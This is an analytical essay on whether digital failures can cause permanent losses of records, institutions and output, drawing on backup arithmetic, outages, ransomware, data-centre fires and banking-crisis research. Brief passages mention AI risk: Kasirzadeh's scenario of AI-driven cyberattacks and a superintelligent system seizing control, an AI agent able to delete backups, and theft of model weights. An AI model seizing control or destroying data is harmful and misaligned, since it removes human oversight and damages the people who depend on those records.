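These assumptions concern how fragile systems become, but collapse also requires other conditions. Manheim adds that people must be unable to return to simpler systems because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired. Failures must also either trigger one another or share a cause. And they must be rare, so that societies have time to build systems too complex to maintain or replace before the first serious failure. A firm that spends a moderate amount on reliability may therefore have fewer but larger failures.

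Manheim's process requires failures to be rare, which gives sceptics a good reply. The CrowdStrike and Kyivstar failures and the three others with known repair times all happened within two years. That looks more like a series of frequent, survivable warnings that would interrupt the process than the long quiet period it needs. Whether they did interrupt it depends on what companies changed afterwards.

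### Does robust computing rescue the sceptic?

Manheim concedes that computer networks are not fragile in the way he describes, because their designers built them to survive failures. If each of the 100 parts has an equally reliable spare that fails independently, the chance of the system stopping falls from 9.5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. But if one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the spare, the chance rises to about 1 per cent, which is why these common-cause failures matter so much to this dispute. Manheim still cautions that engineers protect a network against the faults they expect, using as few backups as they can get away with, and so leave it exposed to faults they did not expect.

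That reservation may be too pessimistic. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a failure that hardly anyone could have planned for. In October 2021 a Facebook engineer entered a mistaken command during routine maintenance, and a bug in the tool meant to catch such mistakes let it through. The command disconnected all of the company's data centres. Facebook's servers then automatically stopped broadcasting the information other networks needed to find them, and the failure at first kept staff from reaching the affected systems, even in person. Service still returned in six hours. People can evidently repair faults that no designer foresaw, provided they can eventually reach the machines.

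The concession therefore strengthens the sceptics' claim that computer systems recover, but most of their opponents had already granted that. It offers the dairy farmer much less reassurance because, although engineers designed the server network to keep running when a server fails, probably nobody designed the farm to run without the network.

### How one failure becomes systemic

Forscey and colleagues distinguish two ways a single digital failure can spread. In a chain reaction, one component fails, then the organisations that depend on it, then their customers, as in the AWS outage. In a contagion, identical copies of something fail at about the same time, even if they don't affect one another, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. The two can combine if a contagion hits several critical components and each starts its own chain reaction.

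A chain reaction mainly threatens institutions, since organisations far from the original failure may run out of money while engineers are still repairing it. Contagion threatens substitutes, because the same flaw can disable a database and its backup, or a company and the rival that would have served its customers. It can also leave too few people to make repairs. Forscey and colleagues observe that firms specialising in emergency response already struggle with routine intrusions, so most victims of a large contagion might wait a long time for help. This can be consistent with Sommer and Brown's point that larger attacks speed up repair, since a fix may be ready in hours but take weeks to reach everyone who needs help installing it.

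Several features of computing make failures more likely to spread, according to Forscey and colleagues. Many companies rely on the same few products, and the links between them are complicated and often secret. Millions of machines share the same flaws, and intelligent attackers can search for the weakest point. In 2019 researchers found flaws in VxWorks, an operating system used in more than 200 million devices, including aviation and industrial equipment. Many of the devices' owners may not have known they depended on it.

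Forscey and colleagues ask four questions about Maersk, the shipping company that NotPetya hit in 2017: whether its backups and recovery plans worked, whether its logistics network had enough slack to absorb the disruption, whether its competitors could take on the extra cargo, and whether its customers could tolerate the delay. Only the first concerns computers, and most of the sceptics' repair times relate to that one. The answers to the other three determine whether the people who depended on Maersk were still in business when its systems returned.

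Forscey and colleagues conclude that a national or global catastrophe in cyberspace will eventually occur. Their evidence for this is weaker than their account of how failures spread. They acknowledge that the consequences of every event so far were contained, that none came close to the 2008 financial crisis or Covid-19, and that modellers have no past catastrophe to calibrate against. One RAND model's estimates of the total cost of Maersk's infection ranged from $3 billion to $57 billion. They also report a minority view that the risk is smaller and concentrated in fewer places than most people believe.

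### Damage that adds up

A society might survive each of these failures and still be weaker for the next. Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this argument about AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper describes an accumulative path, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until an ordinary-sized shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Most writing on AI existential risk instead imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

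Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and infringement of rights have left people distrustful and markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, false stories that spread before the blackout turn people against one another, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Only part of her argument concerns purely digital failures, because much of that background involves no failure. Surveillance software, for example, may be working as its owners intend.

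To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a country can manage for ten weeks without its payment system. Each failure uses up two weeks' worth of stocks and goodwill, and people rebuild one week's worth before the next. After six failures and recoveries, the country can manage for only four weeks, so a five-week outage that it could once have survived now does lasting harm. If people rebuild two weeks' worth each time, the reserves do not shrink. The outcome depends mostly on the rate of rebuilding, which Kasirzadeh does not estimate. She calls for simulations and for monitoring that would detect when a society was approaching a threshold.

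She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence of how fast trouble spreads, but economies reopened and supply chains recovered, so if anything it counts against the harm being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the claim that a failure can spread is much weaker than the claim that nobody could recover from it, and that each needs its own evidence.

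Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people's efforts to resist. This is a little unfair, because she allows for local recoveries and for a capacity to self-correct that weakens over time. But she gives little reason why people who had lived through several bad outages would not keep more cash at home or vote for politicians who promised backups. Jedlička doesn't think such reactions always help. He expects serious social conflict over AI, which could slow or reverse the decline, or cause a sudden break of its own.

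### Possible routes and likely ones

The sceptics' best general answer is that a possible route may still be unlikely. Each route requires a loss during the failure and no remedy afterwards, and people have strong reasons to find remedies. If a bank fails, another can buy its branches, and if a register disappears, officials can ask owners to bring in their deeds. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that aviation, medicine and finance developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, but add that past adaptation does not guarantee adequate safeguards next time.

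This answer is strong against a bare list of things that could go wrong. It is weaker where the substitute depends on the same system as the thing it replaces, or where it arrives only after people have suffered the harm it was meant to prevent. Further argument about what is conceivable won't settle how often that happens, but evidence on these questions could:

- When a failure destroys the main copy of an essential record, how often do the backups go too, and how much have people managed to rebuild?
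- Do institutions run out of money or authority faster than engineers can restore their systems?
- Where an institution has failed with its buildings and staff intact, did an adequate successor appear, and how soon?
- Have people who gained power or property during a short disruption kept it once the disruption ended?
- Does recovery get slower when failures come close together?

One well-documented case would be enough to show that a digital failure can cause such a loss. Estimating how likely that is would also require counting the failures that could have caused the same loss but did not.

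## Whether essential records can be lost for good

Offices protect records from permanent loss mainly by keeping extra copies. This works very well against some causes of loss and hardly at all against others.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a land registry keeps three copies of its register, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the copies fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of losses have a common cause that destroys every copy at once. Each copy still has a 1 per cent chance of failing, but the chance of losing all three becomes

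0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005

or about 5 in 10,000, some 500 times higher. Nearly all of that comes from the common cause. Three separate accidents in the same year, the second term, add less than one in a million.

The number of copies affects only the second term, so a fourth copy exposed to the same cause would barely reduce the risk. A fourth copy that the cause can't reach, with its own 1 per cent chance of failing, would cut it to about 5 in a million. The 5 per cent is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If only one loss in 200 had a common cause, the risk would still be about 50 times what it would be if all losses were independent.

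Several copies of a record can be lost at once if they depend on the same building, supplier or password, or if one mistake affects them all. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had paid for duplicate systems in two locations, and the deletion removed both. Members couldn't see their accounts for about a week, but the fund recovered its data, partly because it also kept backups with another provider.

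Deletions spread because many "copies" are replicas, which repeat every change, including a deletion, within seconds so that a second machine can take over if the first breaks. Nightly backups are safer, but whoever controls an account that can delete the database, whether a clerk, a thief or an AI agent, can often delete the backups too.

When ransomware damages backups, the attackers usually intended it. A victim who can restore everything has little reason to pay, so attackers tend to look for the backups before they encrypt anything. Software that synchronises folders may also automatically replace good files with encrypted ones.

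Routine backups also preserve silent corruption. If a bank keeps daily backups for 90 days, and a bug starts to misstate balances 120 days before anybody notices, every backup it still has contains errors. Keeping a tape offline doesn't help once the bank has recorded over it.

Such an integrity failure can take far more work to repair than a deletion. Say a register holds a million entries, and a clerk needs ten minutes to check or re-create one from outside evidence. If 1,000 entries vanish, the clerk can locate the gaps and re-create the entries in about 170 hours, or a month's work. If 1,000 entries are wrong and nothing marks them, the clerk may have to check all million, which would take about a century. Some people who benefit from the errors will also insist that the altered entries are correct. The century is an upper limit, because good logs or a clean older copy would narrow the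 search considerably.

### Losses that began in software

Code Spaces, a small company that stored programmers' source code, is about the clearest case of a digital failure destroying an organisation. In June 2014 an intruder got into the control panel for its rented Amazon servers and demanded money. When staff tried to take back control, the intruder used spare logins to delete machines, data and backups. Within about twelve hours most of these were gone, including what the company called its offsite backups. Code Spaces announced that it could not carry on.

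How much its customers lost depended on which program they used to track changes to their code. Git normally puts a project's complete history on every programmer's machine, so a Git team could lose its host and still have everything. Subversion, an older program, usually leaves programmers with only the latest version, so some Subversion users probably lost years of earlier versions for good, although they still had the current code.

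Indonesia came close to a much larger loss. On 20 June 2024 ransomware locked a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, disrupting more than 200 public bodies and causing queues at airport immigration desks. The government refused to pay the $8 million ransom. The head of the national cyber agency told parliament that 98 per cent of the data in the centre had no backup. Backup was optional, and officials said agencies had gone without it to save money.

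In early July the attackers apologised and published the key for free, and officials said it unlocked the files they tested. The education ministry had meanwhile asked student grant applicants to upload their documents again. This recovery gives little support to the sceptics' claim that a copy usually survives somewhere, since much of it depended on the criminals changing their minds. Ukraine's state registers are much better evidence, because officials restored them from surviving copies after an attack that December.

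Synapse, an American company, kept the ledgers that connected finance apps to the banks holding their customers' money. Its data never went missing, but after it filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, a dispute over access to its system led to a freeze in May that cut more than 100,000 people off from about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers should have had. The money was in pooled accounts at several banks whose books disagreed with Synapse's, and the bankrupt company couldn't pay for a full investigation.

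One of the banks, Evolve, paid accountants to work out what it owed. It then offered one customer about $130 of the roughly $94,000 he had deposited. In 2025 a federal consumer agency reached a settlement designed to let it compensate customers from a fund of penalties, but this left open who had owned what. Synapse is an imperfect example of a purely digital failure, because bad bookkeeping, and perhaps misconduct, mattered at least as much as any software. But it does show that an integrity failure can persist even when the computers work, since reinstalling the ledger software would have brought back the same disputed numbers.

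### Two Ethereum failures and two decisions

Ethereum is a ledger of digital money and programs. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of it, so its data is very unlikely to be lost. Two accidents on Ethereum show that whether a record survives is a separate question from whether people are willing to correct it.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum ledger. It had attracted about 14 per cent of all ether, the ledger's currency. In June 2016 an attacker found that the program paid out money before it updated the balance, so the same money could be withdrawn repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund that would not release it for several weeks.

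Ethereum's developers used those weeks to propose an exceptional change to the ledger. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, 87 per cent of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted software that moved the money to a program from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger, in which the theft was never reversed, continues as Ethereum Classic.

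The second accident involved a popular ether wallet made by Parity Technologies, which had put code that hundreds of wallets needed into one shared program. In November 2017 a user who was apparently experimenting found that nobody owned this program, claimed it, and triggered its self-destruct function. This froze 587 wallets containing about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million, although nothing was stolen. It was a small common-cause failure, since one deletion disabled wallets with different owners and keys.

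A fairly simple fix, proposed in 2018, would have put working code back at the same address and let the owners use their wallets again. In another poll weighted by holdings, about 55 per cent of the vote was against it and 39 per cent in favour. Nobody adopted the proposal, and the ether is still frozen.

The DAO's investors got their money back and Parity's customers did not, for three reasons. The DAO rescue had a deadline, because the attacker would soon have been able to spend the stolen ether, whereas nobody could move Parity's frozen ether. The frozen amount was only about 0.5 per cent of all ether, so far fewer voters had money at stake. The DAO rescue had also split the network, and by 2018 many feared that a second rescue would make the ledger's records look open to negotiation.

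The ether lost at Parity is still on the ledger, and a majority could release it next month. But nine years have passed and opposition to such rescues has hardened, so there seems to be no realistic way to recover it. Whether the loss is irreversible depends on whether that is enough to count. At Parity the engineering was easier than winning agreement, although sceptics usually treat recovery as an engineering problem. The same could be true of a corrupted land register if the people who gained from the errors had enough votes to block a correction.

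### Fires and drone strikes

The largest recent losses of data had physical causes, but they do test whether organisations had kept the copies that sceptics count on.

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery sparked at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries away from the servers as a safety measure. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's national AI strategy committee, records that all 709 government systems in the building stopped and that the last came back on 30 December, 95 days later.

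The 709 figure counts systems, and a storage service can work again without its old files. G-Drive, where about 125,000 officials kept working documents, was in the burned room. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup, because the government classed it as large, low-performance storage. asiae.co.kr's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* quotes an interior ministry official who called it "completely lost". The ministry believed that final reports had survived in a separate approval system, so the loss is mainly drafts, notes and reference files. The Ministry of Personnel Management was the worst affected, as it reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive. The committee's plan, written five months after the fire, mentions no recovery of the files.

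The number of terabytes lost is a poor guide to how much the loss matters. A land register with 100 million entries of 2,000 characters each takes up only 0.2 terabytes, but losing it could hurt a country much more than losing 858 terabytes of drafts. The same news report converts the 858 terabytes into 22.3 trillion printed pages. This conversion must be wrong, because it would leave only about 38 characters per page.

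After a fire at a private data centre in October 2022, the Korean government tightened the rules for companies, but the committee found that the state's own precautions were still inadequate. In March 2024 one agency asked for a standby system for a top-priority service, and the government data centre replied that it could not build one until it had settled its policy. The audit board reached a similar conclusion. It found that illegal electrical work by an unregistered firm started a chain of failures and that lax backup and recovery made the damage worse, according to the Korean news report *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김, 2026).

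Amazon's customers in the Gulf had more protection and still lost data. Amazon Web Services divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not disable two zones. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. A second Bahraini zone went down in April. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September Amazon stopped trying to recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Work on the other two continues.

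The zones were meant to protect against fires and power cuts, but the war caused more than one of them to fail. Most customers had moved away by September, using backups or finding other ways to manage without the data. The database specialist who blogs as way0utwest (2026) notes in *Data Lost in the Cloud* that Amazon advised customers to copy or move their data when the first strikes came. A software failure that deletes everything in an hour would leave them no time to do so.

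The loss at Yandex, the Russian internet company, may be the biggest of the three, though its size is uncertain. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centres in October 2026. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it could not restore 2.84 per cent of customer data in Yandex Cloud but had restored the rest.

Reports differ on what the 2.84 per cent is a share of. Meduza treats it as a share of all customer data and uses the company's 2025 results to estimate the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, more than a hundred times the Korean loss. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) treats it as a share of the data that the strikes affected. If half of all customer data was in the damaged centres, the loss would then be about 50,000 terabytes. Yandex did not disclose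 the amount of data, the number of customers or its method of calculation, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026).

Yandex also said the affected customers had no backups "on the platform", so some may have had copies elsewhere. Customers who used its backup service lost nothing. Yandex has since turned that service on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can opt out.

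Most of the unprotected data in Surabaya, at Daejeon and at Yandex could have been backed up, but somebody had decided against it or never got round to it. Backups are cheap and well known, as sceptics can fairly say, but that was also true before each of these failures, and a data centre full of government records still lacked them.

### What happened to burned paper registers

These losses are too recent to show what people can rebuild over decades, but three fires in paper archives are old enough. Those fires also had physical causes, and copying records was far more expensive then than it is now.

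| Fire | What burned | How people rebuilt it | How long it took | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, May 1871 | About 8 million records of births, marriages and deaths from before 1860 | A commission gathered family papers, notaries' copies and church registers | About 25 years, until 1897 | Roughly two-thirds of the records |
| San Francisco, April 1906 | Most of the city's land, birth and death records | Courts confirmed the titles of people in possession of land, with help from private title companies' copies | New law within two months; court cases for years | Most birth and death records |
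| Dublin, June 1922 | Most of the Irish public record office's holdings, which covered seven centuries | Archivists collected copies and transcripts from other archives | Still under way; a large online reconstruction opened in 2022 | Most census returns from 1821 to 1851, and many wills and parish registers |

French law required two sets of registers, so Paris kept one at the city hall and the other at the law courts, a short walk away. Both burned in the same week, as the army put down the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that had held the city for two months. A double loss would have seemed almost impossible to anyone who assumed that the risks to the two buildings were independent. Most registers from 1860 onwards survived because the district town halls had copies by then.

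San Francisco came closer to replacing its lost land records than to restoring them. Under a state law of June 1906, an owner in peaceful possession of a plot could sue everyone who might have a claim to it. The owner had to publish a notice and post it on the land, and if nobody proved a better claim, the court issued a new title. The United States Supreme Court upheld the procedure in 1911. The procedure worked because most occupants were the owners and their neighbours knew it. In other places, people have used the destruction of a register to take land that wasn't theirs.

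When the fire destroyed San Francisco's birth records, American law barred most Chinese immigrants from entering the country and from becoming citizens, but anyone born in the United States was a citizen. Many Chinese men then said they had been born in San Francisco, and officials had no register to disprove it. Some later brought in unrelated young men as their sons. The loss gave these families a way around an unjust law. It also changed who counted as a citizen, and finding the registers later could not have undone that change.

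An explosion destroyed Dublin's record treasury at the start of the Irish Civil War. Ireland could still trace most of its land transactions because the Registry of Deeds was in another part of the city. A century later, an online reconstruction recovered a large amount of material with the help of a 1919 catalogue of the archive's contents. But most of the census returns had never been copied, so what remains of them is mainly printed totals and scattered extracts.

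These cases support the sceptics on what matters most for a working society. Paris, San Francisco and Ireland all went on registering births and selling houses, and people tended to start by rebuilding the records that the living needed. The permanent losses mostly affected historians and descendants. But people could rebuild only because families, churches and title companies had kept papers that the fires didn't reach. An office that issues nothing on paper today would have to rely on emails its customers had saved, and those could be lost in the same failure if they were stored with the same cloud provider.

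### When the copies are the problem

Each extra copy of a record makes it less likely that every copy will be lost, but more likely that at least one will be stolen, which is enough to expose the record. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Encryption reduces the risk of exposure by making a stolen copy useless without the key. It also creates a new common cause of loss, because an owner who loses the key cannot read any of the copies.

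In 2015 the United States government disclosed that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had copied records from the Office of Personnel Management, which administers the federal civil service. They took personnel files on 4.2 million people, background investigations covering 21.5 million, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The background investigations included security clearance forms, which list relatives, foreign contacts, debts, past drug use and psychiatric treatment. The office still had all its data, but restoring its systems, even the same afternoon, would not have helped the people whose records were copied.

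Congress paid for years of identity protection against fraud, but that doesn't help an intelligence officer whose fingerprints a foreign service can now match at a border, since fingerprints can't be replaced. The files become less useful as people retire and die, but someone who joined at 25 in 2015 might still be working, and still be exposed, in the 2050s.

The same problem arises with the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts. Many of them thought the leading laboratories protected their weights too poorly, given their strategic value. They also worried that a laboratory might not discover a theft for a long time, or might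 hear of it from someone else.

Model weights can leak without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not recall the copies. The consequences were modest, partly because Meta released a better model that July for anyone to download. The main reason to doubt that stolen weights do lasting harm is that an outdated model gives a thief little advantage over people who use free ones. The argument is weaker if the stolen model can do something dangerous, because it keeps that ability even after newer models are released, though better defences might make the ability less useful.

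### What a civilizational loss would require

Several of these failures reached well beyond the organisation where they began, but none came close to civilizational scale. Indonesia's failure affected much of its government, and Amazon's permanent losses were in two countries. The DAO and Parity had users all over the world, and the American personnel theft exposed the data of more than 20 million people.

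Code Spaces was tiny, but its case shows that permanent loss through software is possible. We can't estimate a rate from the list, because for every case like Code Spaces, presumably thousands of firms restored a backup and told nobody.

A civilization would lose essential records for good only if the same kind of record were destroyed in many countries within a short time. If 20 countries each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing their land registers in a given year, the chance that independent accidents destroyed all 20 that year would be 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. Practically all of the risk therefore comes from a shared cause, such as a malicious update to database software that most of the countries use, or a flaw in a backup product that they all bought. The same cause would also have to destroy offline copies and the deeds, bank statements and emails that people would use to reconstruct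 the records. Even then, a country that could reissue titles, as San Francisco did, would have a working replacement for its land register.

Slow corruption is probably the most likely way to lose records that have offline copies, because routine backups eventually replace the good copies with corrupted ones. But people check their records, and if a shared bug changed bank balances, customers would complain within days. Pension contributions, land boundaries and old medical notes are more exposed, since people may not look at them for twenty years. Countries keep such records in many formats, often on old systems that have little in common, which limits how far one bug can spread. That protection weakens as governments move to the same few cloud providers and software suppliers.

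The best reason for optimism is that the most important registers are small. Estonia keeps copies of its key registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. A cheaper precaution would be to write the text of the land and population registers to a few disks every year and store them offline permanently. If the disks survived and remained readable, a later failure could destroy at most the changes made since the last yearly copy, even if it reached every online copy.

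## Whether institutions return after a failure that destroys nothing physical

An organisation is harder to copy than its data. It depends on staff who expect wages and customers who assume it will still exist next year, and both can leave even if no desk or server is damaged. A copy of last year's land register is of little use if the registry has closed and its clerks have found other work.

### How a firm can die with its lorries intact

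Firms usually close because they run out of cash, which can happen even when they are profitable. Suppose a haulage company spends £1 million a week, earns about the same and has £4 million in the bank. Its customers pay four weeks after being billed. An attack wipes its billing system, and for six weeks the company delivers goods using paper notes but sends no bills.

For the first four weeks the company's bank balance looks normal because customers are still paying for earlier work, but then the payments stop. Engineers finish the repair at the end of week six, and the company sends all its delayed invoices at once, but the first payments don't arrive until week 11. The £4 million runs out at the end of week eight, two weeks after the computers start working again.

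By then customers owe the company £8 million, so a bank ought to lend it the £2 million it needs to reach week 11. But the bank will want to see accounts, and if the attack also destroyed the delivery records, the company can't prove what anyone owes it. Drivers who fear for their wages start to leave, and customers who no longer trust the company sign with a rival.

Ransomware hit KNP Logistics, a haulage group based in Kettering in the English Midlands, in June 2023. In late September the group went into administration, a British procedure in which outside specialists take over an insolvent company. About 730 people lost their jobs, according to Motor Transport's *Cyber attack pushes KNP Logistics into administration with loss of 730 jobs* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *158-year-old company forced to close after ransomware attack* (2025) reported that some 500 lorries came off the road and that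 the attackers had apparently got in through an employee's weak password.

It is hard to say how much the attack contributed to KNP's insolvency. KNP's joint administrator said the attack had prevented it from securing urgent investment (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Logistics Firm Forced to Close After Ransomware Breach*). He also mentioned difficult market conditions and said KNP was struggling before the attack (The Record, *UK logistics firm blames ransomware attack for insolvency, 730 redundancies*). During the pandemic the group had announced its first profit since 2016. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *One cyber incident away from insolvency* (2023) calls the attack the catalyst and says such outcomes are relatively rare. That seems about right. A haulier with healthy finances would probably have found a lender, and KNP might have found one too without the attack.

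Other closures that followed digital attacks have similarly mixed causes.

| Organisation | What the attack did | Other troubles | Who took over its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNP Logistics, England, failed 2023 | Disrupted operations and blocked new investment | Weak finances, poor market | A rival bought one subsidiary |
| St Margaret's Health, Illinois, closed 2023 | Stopped a hospital billing insurers for months in 2021 | Covid-19, staff shortages | Another hospital group reopened one of its two hospitals in 2024 |
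| Lincoln College, Illinois, closed 2022 | Cut off recruitment and fundraising data for about three months | Covid-19, falling enrolment | Other colleges offered places to its students |
| Vastaamo, Finland, bankrupt 2021 | Exposed psychotherapy notes, which a blackmailer used against patients | Poor data security | Another provider bought the business |

Lincoln College had recovered its data by March 2022 but closed in May. The restored data showed that too few students had signed up for the autumn, and the attack can explain only some of that shortfall. St Margaret's closed more than two years after its attack, so its closure is even harder to attribute to the attack. Managers of a failed organisation also have an incentive to blame a hacker. No known study supports the often-repeated claim that 60 per cent of small firms close within six months of a cyberattack, and the American non-profit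 usually named as the source has disowned it.

In all four cases, somebody else took on at least part of the work. *730 jobs go at collapsed logistics firm*, from TheBusinessDesk.com, reports that Kinaxia Logistics bought KNP's Nelson Distribution, which saved 170 jobs. The 500 lorries that stopped were only about one in a thousand of Britain's heavy goods vehicles, so customers could find others. But for about ten months, people in Illinois who had relied on St Margaret's had to travel roughly half an hour to an emergency department, even though both hospital buildings still stood nearby.

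All these replacements came from organisations that the attack had not affected, and a common-cause failure might leave no organisation unaffected. No digital failure has stopped a whole industry for long, so the nearest large-scale evidence comes from banking crises.

### What banking crises leave behind

A banking crisis wipes out deposits, loans and shares and bankrupts many firms, but it leaves their factories standing. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) studied 190 countries and found no significant rebound in output after financial crises, although economists used to assume that output would soon return to its earlier path.

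Their method starts with an equation for economic growth:

g<sub>t</sub> = a + b<sub>1</sub>g<sub>t−1</sub> + … + b<sub>4</sub>g<sub>t−4</sub> + c<sub>0</sub>D<sub>t</sub> + … + c<sub>4</sub>D<sub>t−4</sub>

Here g<sub>t</sub> is a country's growth in year t, and D is 1 in a year when a crisis begins and 0 otherwise. The constant a differs between countries. The b terms capture momentum, since one bad year tends to follow another. The c terms measure how much growth a crisis removes in its first year and in each of the next four. The lost growth adds up to a lasting loss of output equal to (c<sub>0</sub> + … + c<sub>4</sub>) / (1 − b<sub>1</sub> − … − b<sub>4</sub>).

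The economist Hannes Mueller re-ran this regression in *Growth Dynamics* (Mueller 2012), a comment with the same main title as the original paper. For banking crises, with data from 125 countries, his c terms add up to −5.98 and his b terms to 0.22, so output ends up 5.98 / (1 − 0.22), or about 7.7 per cent, below where it would have been. The gap is about 2 per cent in the first year and 8.5 per cent by the fifth, and it barely narrows after that.

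*Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a later review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, puts the loss from banking crises at a somewhat higher, round figure of 10 per cent. It puts the loss at 5 per cent for balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and 15 per cent when both kinds of crisis happen together.

### A lower level and slower growth

A permanent loss of output can mean that an economy never regains its old level of output, or that it regains that level but stays below the path it would otherwise have followed. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 2 per cent annually. If a crisis cuts output by 10 per cent and growth then returns to 2 per cent, output passes 100 again in just over five years, but even a century later it is still 10 per cent lower than it would have been without the crisis.

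If output instead doesn't drop but growth slows to 1.5 per cent for good, the gap is still slightly under 10 per cent after 20 years. After a century it is 39 per cent and still widening. Cerra and Saxena found the first kind of loss, a lower level of output. That loss is real and perhaps permanent, but a country 8 per cent poorer than it might have been still has banks, courts and food.

The distinction also explains why people can disagree about whether an economy recovered from a crisis. Cerra and colleagues cite a study of 100 banking crises in which income per person took about eight years on average to regain its old level. That is a slow but complete recovery when measured against the old level, but it may be no recovery at all when measured against the old path.

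### How well the finding has held up

Cerra and Saxena's equation follows the direct effect of a crisis for only four years after the year it begins, so it would largely miss a rebound that began in year six. Other economists objected that small changes to the equation altered the result, and that it treats all shocks as fading at the same rate. Some shocks to output are permanent, so such a model will tend to make banking crises look permanent too.

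Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, tried to fix both problems. They estimated the effect separately for one year after a crisis, two years after, and so on, instead of projecting one equation forward. In 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, the average banking crisis still reduced output by up to 10 per cent five years later, with little sign of recovery. The loss was 14 per cent in Africa and 6 per cent elsewhere.

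The result is weaker for rich countries. *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (Romer and Romer, 2017) uses half-yearly reports on 24 of them to grade how badly each country's lenders were struggling at the time. The fall in output typically peaked at about 6 per cent, or 4 per cent under another method, and was persistent. But it varied greatly between countries. Norway and the United States lost little after their troubles in the early 1990s, Japan lost a great deal, and leaving out Greece alone reduces the average fall by more than a percentage point. An earlier version, *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, covered only the years before the 2008 crisis and described the declines as "often temporary".

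Even very large economic losses seem to fade over a long enough period. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić (2024), in *Recovery from economic disasters*, studied 180 episodes since the early nineteenth century in which output fell by at least 10 per cent, many of them in wartime. The average loss exceeded 26 per cent in the first few years, stayed above 20 per cent for two decades and took more than 50 years to disappear. After 20 years, it would have looked permanent to an economist studying the data and to most of the people who had lived through it.

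It is also unclear whether bank distress causes the decline in output. Banks get into trouble when the economy is already failing, and Romer and Romer say their evidence on causation is at most suggestive. Cerra and Saxena found that growth forecasts before financial crises were too optimistic. Some of the lost output may therefore have depended on loans that nobody should have made.

However, a temporary stoppage could plausibly do lasting damage. People who stay out of work lose skills, and firms that are short of money cut research. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, a study of the United States, found that some slumps in demand permanently reduced employment and investment, mainly by pushing the least productive workers into long-term unemployment or out of the labour force.

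### Bombed cities and abandoned towns

Physical destruction can have little lasting effect. In 1944 and 1945, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines whether the worst-hit cities stayed smaller than they would otherwise have been. It compares each city's growth during the war with its growth from 1947 to 1960, using deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombing.

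The estimated coefficient linking a city's wartime losses to its later growth was close to −1. A coefficient of exactly −1 would mean that a city that shrank by 30 per cent relative to the others later regained all of it. If the damage had been permanent, the coefficient would have been 0. Most cities were back at their old relative size within about 15 years. Even Nagasaki had returned to its earlier trend by 1960, and Hiroshima by about 1975. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list similar findings for Germany and Vietnam.

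Davis and Weinstein attribute much of this to geography, since a good harbour is still useful after an air raid, but the towns of the Roman Empire show that geography can't explain everything. When the western empire collapsed in the fifth century, town life shrank badly in what is now France and ended for a time in Britain. Michaels and Rauch (2018) used this contrast as a natural experiment in *Resetting the Urban Network* and found that medieval towns were more likely to stand on Roman sites in France than in Britain. Sixteen of France's 20 largest cities are near Roman towns, compared with three of Britain's, according to a summary of the research posted by Climateer Investing (2019).

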